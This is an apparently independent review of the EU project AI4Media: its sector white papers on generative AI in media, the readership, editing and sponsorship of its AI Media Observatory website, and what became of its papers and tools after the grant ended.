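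The paper is based mainly on consultation with organisations that have their own research teams or an active role in AI development, and it warns that others may have different experiences. A local newspaper without developers can hardly build its own version of a product, so it probably buys finished tools or goes without. Most of the 17 experts named are archive heads, project managers or technical staff, and none has the job title of journalist or editor. The paper's account of employees' fears therefore comes mainly from people who introduce AI, not from those who have to use it.

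### Generative AI by sector

Plaum and colleagues wrote separate chapters on their own fields. Their assessments apply to the models of mid-2024.

| Sector | Uses | Risks and limits | Advice or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Finding claims, comparing them with sources, summarising results | Invented facts, poor grasp of context | Keep human fact-checkers; develop tools with researchers |
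| Video production | Adapting programme descriptions to viewers, drafting scripts, animation, finding topics in transcripts | Inconsistent pictures, dependence on one supplier | Define the task first; keep expertise in-house |
| Content moderation | Making images to train recognition software | Software that fails on real images | Balance artificial and real images |
| Game testing | Reading error logs, spotting display faults | Disruption of established processes | Low cost, acceptable precision, easy integration |
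| Game music | Placeholders, music for low-budget games | Little control, no reaction to the action, unoriginal music | Solve control and interaction first |
| Music composition | Creating, extending and converting music | Copyright disputes, models too large for live performance | Smaller models that run in real time |

The moderation chapter, by Angel Spasov of Imagga, has the most detailed example. Software that recognises extremist symbols must be trained on many pictures, and suitable ones are scarce. Imagga trained an image generator on about twenty pictures of swastikas, used it to produce the symbol in many other settings, and then trained the recognition software on the new pictures.

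Imagga used a related method against racial bias. Google's image recognition had once labelled a thermometer a "gun" when a dark-skinned person held it, but an "electronic device" when a light-skinned person did. To prevent such mistakes, Imagga's software marks the hand in a photo and regenerates it with a different skin colour, keeping the object's label the same. The recognition software should then learn to ignore skin colour. Spasov reports better results but gives no error rates, so we can't tell how much either method helped.

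The American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact tested ChatGPT in early 2023 and found many errors, including invented information. By 2024, Alexander Plaum of Deutsche Welle expected language models to become essential assistants in fact-checking, but not to decide alone what was true.

The paper ends with five recommendations for the whole industry: ethical AI development, cooperation, staff training, careful handling of data, and common standards for labelling AI content. They are reasonable but would suit almost any industry. The advice in the individual chapters is more useful, although most of it rests on the authors' own experience. RAI's chapter, for example, relies on the view from its research department, whereas RAI surveyed some 75 people for its 2022 paper. The game music chapter is an exception, as it also draws on surveys and interviews with professionals.

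### What changed between 2022 and 2024

The main question shifted from which tools people wanted in 2022 to how to fit AI into an organisation, and what the organisation might lose by doing so, in 2024. The disinformation paper had treated generative AI mainly as a source of fakes, but by 2024 the papers also treated it as a tool for fact-checkers, producers and composers.

Chaja Libot of VRT co-wrote both the 2022 news paper and the 2024 paper on adoption. In 2022, Libot and colleagues expected AI to take over tedious tasks and leave journalists more time for creative work. According to the experts consulted in 2024, this often didn't happen, at least in the short term, and AI tools frequently created new repetitive tasks. The two papers don't measure the same thing, since the people consulted in 2022 were asked about tools they might like, while those consulted in 2024 had introduced some.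 I'd give more weight to the 2024 paper because it draws on experience.

VRT's Smart News Assistant also changed. In 2022 it was meant to be a "Swiss Army Knife" for all of a journalist's work. By March 2024, according to AI4Media (2024), VRT was using it as a separate test environment where editors-in-chief could see what a new AI function did before deciding whether to adopt it. The demonstration video on Futurium, a European Commission website, shows the assistant turning stories into Instagram posts and vertical videos. Fact-checking had been more popular in the survey, but Deutsche Welle and ATC already covered it in their use case.

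### How media organisations use AI now

According to the European Commission, 35% of news media companies used AI tools in 2024, but this figure doesn't cover what they used them for. Reuters' *AI and the Future of News* describes newsrooms that use AI to process press releases, generate content and produce multimedia versions of stories, with people checking the results. It also presents personalised news as a major advantage. Reuters sells news to other media, so it has some reason to be optimistic, but the routine tasks and human checks closely match what VRT's journalists asked for in 2022.

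A newer use is to let the audience question the news directly. *EBU Neo* (Noir, 2025) describes Neo, a chatbot from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the association of public service broadcasters. When a user asks a question, Neo searches for relevant stories by EBU members, then writes an answer based on them. All five tools in VRT's 2022 survey were for journalists, who could correct a mistake before publication. An editor can check the stories a chatbot draws on, but not every answer before the user reads it.

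## The Observatory: how it was run, who read it and what remained

The Observatory was meant to fill gaps like the one in the first societal-impact paper, which came out too early to cover chatbots such as Neo. Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues call the Observatory a "living document" that editors could keep up to date, whereas a report is a snapshot. Their example is the release of ChatGPT, after which media organisations drafted many new policies on AI. Design work on the site had begun in spring 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT appeared, so the chatbot wasn't the reason for building it.

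### Three sections and six editors

The Observatory had three main parts, plus a calendar of events:

- **Your AI Media Feed:** reports, news articles, blog posts and other texts, some by AI4Media partners and some on other websites
- **Let's Talk AI and Media:** interviews, talks and panel discussions on video
- **Find an AI Media Expert:** a directory of technical, legal and social experts with their contact details

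The University of Amsterdam, KU Leuven and the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision worked out what the site should do and how to run it. LOBA, the project partner in charge of communication, designed and built the site. In the site's privacy policy, AI4Media names the University of Amsterdam as legally responsible for personal data and LOBA, under its company name Globaz S.A., as the site's host.

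The first editorial board had six members:

- Anna Schjøtt Hansen, University of Amsterdam (editor-in-chief)
- Candela Bravo, LOBA (editorial oversight and support)
- Frédéric Precioso, Université Côte d'Azur
- Rasa Bočytė, Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision
- Noémie Krack, KU Leuven
- Lidia Dutkiewicz, KU Leuven

Only people from the consortium could join. Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues had hoped for a mix of technical, social and legal experts and use-case partners. They got most of this mix, but nobody from a broadcaster or newspaper joined. Four of the six editors also co-wrote the second societal-impact paper, so the Observatory and the paper largely reflect the same people's interests.

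### From the form to the website

Anyone could suggest an item through a form on the website. Suppose a journalist finds a report on how AI summaries in search engines affect newspapers. The journalist fills in the form with a link, a short heading and a sentence or two on why the report matters. It then has to fit one of five topics:

- policy and legislation
- social and ethical AI
- environmental impact
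- trends and technical innovation
- societal impacts

The report on search engines would qualify because it covers a societal impact. The rules exclude purely technical papers, so an academic paper that only presents a faster method for recognising faces would not qualify, but a blog post explaining what the same method could do for a television archive would.

One editor checks the suggestion against these rules and decides whether to publish it. If in doubt, the editor can ask a colleague for a second review. LOBA then uploads the item with a picture that follows the guidelines of Better Images of AI, an initiative against stereotyped pictures of AI. In the slightly different account on AI4Media's *Editorial Board* page, the whole board met on the first Thursday of each month to select the items that would appear over the following month. Perhaps one editor checked each suggestion and the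 board made the final choice.

The rules are clear about subject matter but not about quality. For example, they don't require a study to have a minimum sample size or a company to disclose that it sells the product it praises. AI4Media promises in its legal notice that the board reviews items for quality and relevance, but takes no responsibility for the accuracy of outside material. Readers can therefore use the feed as a reading list from people who know the field, but they need to check the claims themselves.

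In practice, most suggestions came from inside the project. The board asked partners for material every month and kept a calendar that required two partners at a time to supply links and a text of their own. This was a sensible way to supply a new website with material, but it depended on people whose working time the grant paid for.

The directory was open to everyone with expertise in AI for the media, as opposed to AI or the media alone. It grew slowly, from 23 people in December 2023 to 26 in August 2024. In July 2025, almost all of the first 25 people listed in AI4Media's *Find an AI Media Expert* worked for organisations that had been project partners. One exception was Jesse McCrosky of the Mozilla Foundation. Most were computer scientists or engineers, and none described themselves as a journalist. A newsroom would have found several people who understood deepfake detection, but few,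 if any, editors who had introduced AI elsewhere.

### Readers before and after the advertising

In December 2023 the Observatory had 74 pieces of content. Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues give these readership figures for the preceding months:

| 2023 | Users | Page views |
|---|---|---|
| July | 50 | 96 |
| August | 33 | 58 |
| September | 46 | 117 |
| October | 61 | 196 |
| November | 2,050 | 2,907 |
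| Sum of these months | 2,240 | 3,374 |
| Total printed in the white paper | 2,468 | 3,781 |

The printed totals exceed the sums by 228 users and 407 page views. The white paper doesn't explain why, but the totals most likely include the trial version's first months. Figures for the Observatory page in AI4Media's final dissemination report (D11.7) imply 321 users and 542 views before September 2023. Subtracting July and August leaves 238 users and 388 views for the months before that, which is close to the gap.

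The official launch in October had little effect on readership, which rose sharply only in November, when LOBA began paying for posts on X, Facebook and LinkedIn. The campaign ran until 31 January 2024. AI4Media reports 16,729 clicks on the campaign's links, about four-fifths of them on X.

Far fewer people seem to have reached the site. From September 2023 to August 2024 the Observatory page had 12,477 views by 8,244 users, including everyone who came without seeing an advertisement. At least 4,200 clicks therefore did not lead to a counted view. Some people may have refused the cookies that the count depends on, or closed the page before it loaded. Some clicks may have been accidental or automated.

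Website statistics show only 2,576 visits from paid social media to the whole AI4Media site over twelve months, though others may be hidden among the "direct" visits, whose origin is unknown. Only 8% of the paid visits, or about 208, counted as engaged, compared with 61% of visits from search engines. In Google Analytics, an engaged visit is roughly one in which someone stayed for more than ten seconds, opened a second page or completed an action that the site tracks.

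AI4Media calls the campaign a success because the Observatory was the most visited part of the site during the campaign, but admits in the same report that its paid social media campaigns need better targeting. I'd give more weight to the admission. Bravo, who helped run the Observatory, co-wrote the report and Schjøtt Hansen reviewed it, so they had no reason to make the results look worse than they were.

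The campaign may still have left some lasting readership. About 9,260 of the year's page views came after November. If December and January each had as many as November, that leaves about 3,440 for February to August, or just under 500 a month. That would be two and a half times October's figure, but modest for a site meant to serve media organisations, policymakers and researchers across Europe.

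The site had also grown by August 2024, when AI4Media counted 113 articles, 43 videos and 26 events. If the earlier figure of 74 covered both articles and videos, their combined number had more than doubled in eight months.

### What these numbers can show

Visits show that people found a page, but not who they were, whether they read anything or whether it changed what they did. The head of an archive who reads an item and discusses it with 20 colleagues counts as one user, as does each person who taps on an advertisement by mistake.

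The Observatory consists largely of links, but at the project meeting in October 2023, LOBA could supply figures only for texts hosted by AI4Media, not for outside articles. The figures may therefore not reflect some of the Observatory's most useful work, which was sending readers to good material elsewhere. Among the hosted texts, the most viewed were the first societal-impact paper, with 365 page views, and AI4Media's research agenda, with 301.

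Downloads are slightly better evidence of interest, because people have to choose a document. Over the whole project, AI4Media counted 494 downloads of the seven sector papers from 2022, an average of about 70 each. All its public deliverables, including the two societal-impact papers, had 224 in total. Visitors showed much more interest in the documents for AI4Media's second call for funding applications, which had 2,150 downloads.

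These figures leave out copies from other websites and copies that readers passed on by email. The videos did no better. In July 2024 AI4Media published short talks on its workshops. By early September, after only about six weeks online, the talk on recommender systems had 3 views, the one on policy had 4 and the one on content moderation had 45.

Better evidence of influence would be a newsroom policy that cites one of the papers, a tool that a developer changed because of one, or enquiries that experts received through the directory.

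### Survival after August 2024

Shortly before the grant ran out, AI4Media (2024) named the Observatory as one of the four pillars of its legacy, along with its network of organisations, its doctoral academy and its research results. Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues had already listed four ways to keep the site going, which the team could combine:

| Option in late 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Partners commit to running the editorial board for at least five years and to writing content | KU Leuven's Centre for IT & IP Law took over the leadership in August 2024 |
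| Someone pays LOBA for maintenance | Five organisations became sponsors |
| The Observatory links up with other EU initiatives, such as the AI-on-demand platform | The platform published AI4Media news, but the Observatory stayed on AI4Media's own website |
| New funding pays for more functions, events and partnerships | In August 2025 the site still had the same three main sections |

The move to KU Leuven made sense because Krack and Dutkiewicz worked at the centre and had been editors from the start, so the new leadership already knew the job. AI4Media's *AI Media Observatory* lists five sponsors: the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision, the Information Technologies Institute of CERTH, Imagga, Université Côte d'Azur and the French research organisation CEA. All five had been partners in the project. Their sponsorship shows that some partners valued the Observatory enough to fund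 it, but no outside media company or foundation joined them. The page doesn't give the amounts or the length of the sponsorships.

CORDIS's *A European Excellence Centre for Media, Society and Democracy* reports that AI4Media had "ensured the sustainability" of the Observatory. That was a fair description in August 2024, when the Observatory had a new home and five sponsors, but it is little evidence of what happened in the years that followed. The details should be in the final exploitation and sustainability plan (D11.6). AI4Media's *Action plan* lists the project's public reports, and under the relevant heading it has three on communication but not this plan.

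The new team kept working until at least January 2025, when Meta announced its plan to replace fact-checkers with notes written by users. AI4Media's *Societal Impact*, a list of items on one of the five topics, includes that plan, studies of how audiences react to AI in journalism, and a Slovenian tool that helps people identify AI-generated content.

The feed carried six items between 12 and 24 June 2025, including a report on bots that crawl cultural heritage websites to collect training data and a guide to how AI is changing search. Both subjects had become pressing since the white papers, so the Observatory was collecting new developments as its founders had intended. The founders had also wanted it to interpret them, but all six items linked to other websites and each had only a one-sentence description, which left little room for interpretation.

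On 8 September 2025, the item of 24 June was still at the top of AI4Media's *Your AI Media Feed*. The home page announced events up to 28 October, but the editors could have entered these months before. A summer break or a lack of time or money would explain the eleven-week gap.

There are no known items dated late 2025 or 2026, so the Observatory's present state is unknown. *Noémie Krack*, an undated biography on the International Institute of Communications website, describes Krack as a member of the editorial board but doesn't show that the board still meets.

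### Where the papers and tools are now

AI4Media planned to keep its whole website online for five years after the project, until August 2029. The site still offered the public reports in August 2025. It is the first place to look for the white papers, but saving a copy is wise because some of them aren't obviously available elsewhere.

The Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision keeps AI4Media's paper on the AI journey in its repository. The University of Amsterdam's repository has a record for the first societal-impact paper, but lists the project site as the place of publication. If that site disappears, the record will still show that the paper existed, but its link will no longer lead to the text.

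The EU's AI-on-demand platform, a website for sharing AI tools, data and news, is another route. In November 2024 it carried a notice by AI4Media that summarised the paper on the AI journey and linked to the full text. According to CORDIS, AI4Media contributed about 200 items to the platform. AI4Media also set up a collection on Zenodo, a public research repository, and arranged for everything in it to appear on the platform too. The collection was still online in March 2026. This is probably the safest arrangement for software, datasets and scientific articles, since it doesn't depend on the project's own site.

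Some of the technical work continued in the projects vera.ai and AI-CODE and in the verification platform Truly Media, according to DW Innovation's *Wrapping Up AI4MEDIA*. During AI4Media, Deutsche Welle and ATC had built a laboratory version of Truly Media, for which the partners first created eight AI services. This version was still unreleased when Alexander Plaum of Deutsche Welle wrote the account in 2025, so the fact-checkers who had said in 2022 what they needed could not yet use it in their daily work. Deutsche Welle also hoped that its departments would soon adopt the project's ideas on trustworthy AI.

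Research projects often end like this. A tool that works in a trial still needs maintenance, user support and computing power, and funding for these is often harder to get than a grant for a new project.

### Interest from outside the consortium

A few organisations outside AI4Media took an interest in the work, mostly by inviting its researchers to speak. After the policy workshop in Pisa, the Dutch research project Designing Responsible AI for Media Applications (DRAMA) asked for a smaller version of it at its closing event. Schjøtt Hansen and Krack gave a half-hour presentation with a short exercise there on 21 November 2023.

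The day before, Krack had spoken at a meeting of employers and trade unions in the audiovisual sector, organised by the EBU and the union federation EURO-MEI. The EBU had contacted Krack to learn more about AI4Media and the problems AI creates for the media. The employees' representatives were worried about jobs and working conditions. Participants also discussed body scans of actors, artificial voices for dubbing and music imitating a particular artist. At both events, AI4Media collected participants' suggestions for policy recommendations in a shared document.

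FIAT/IFTA, the international federation of television archives, also presented the paper on the AI journey on its website, where archive managers are likely to see it. FIAT/IFTA points out that two of its members, the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision and VRT, wrote the paper, so the federation's recommendation isn't wholly independent. The paper did have a reviewer from outside the consortium, Kara Van Malssen of the consulting firm AVP, so it received more external scrutiny than the societal-impact papers.

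The pictures AI4Media commissioned may have reached people who never read its white papers. With Better Images of AI, the project hired artists to illustrate AI without the usual robots. Work by one of the artists, Clarote, appeared on the cover of the *Cambridge Journal of Artificial Intelligence*.
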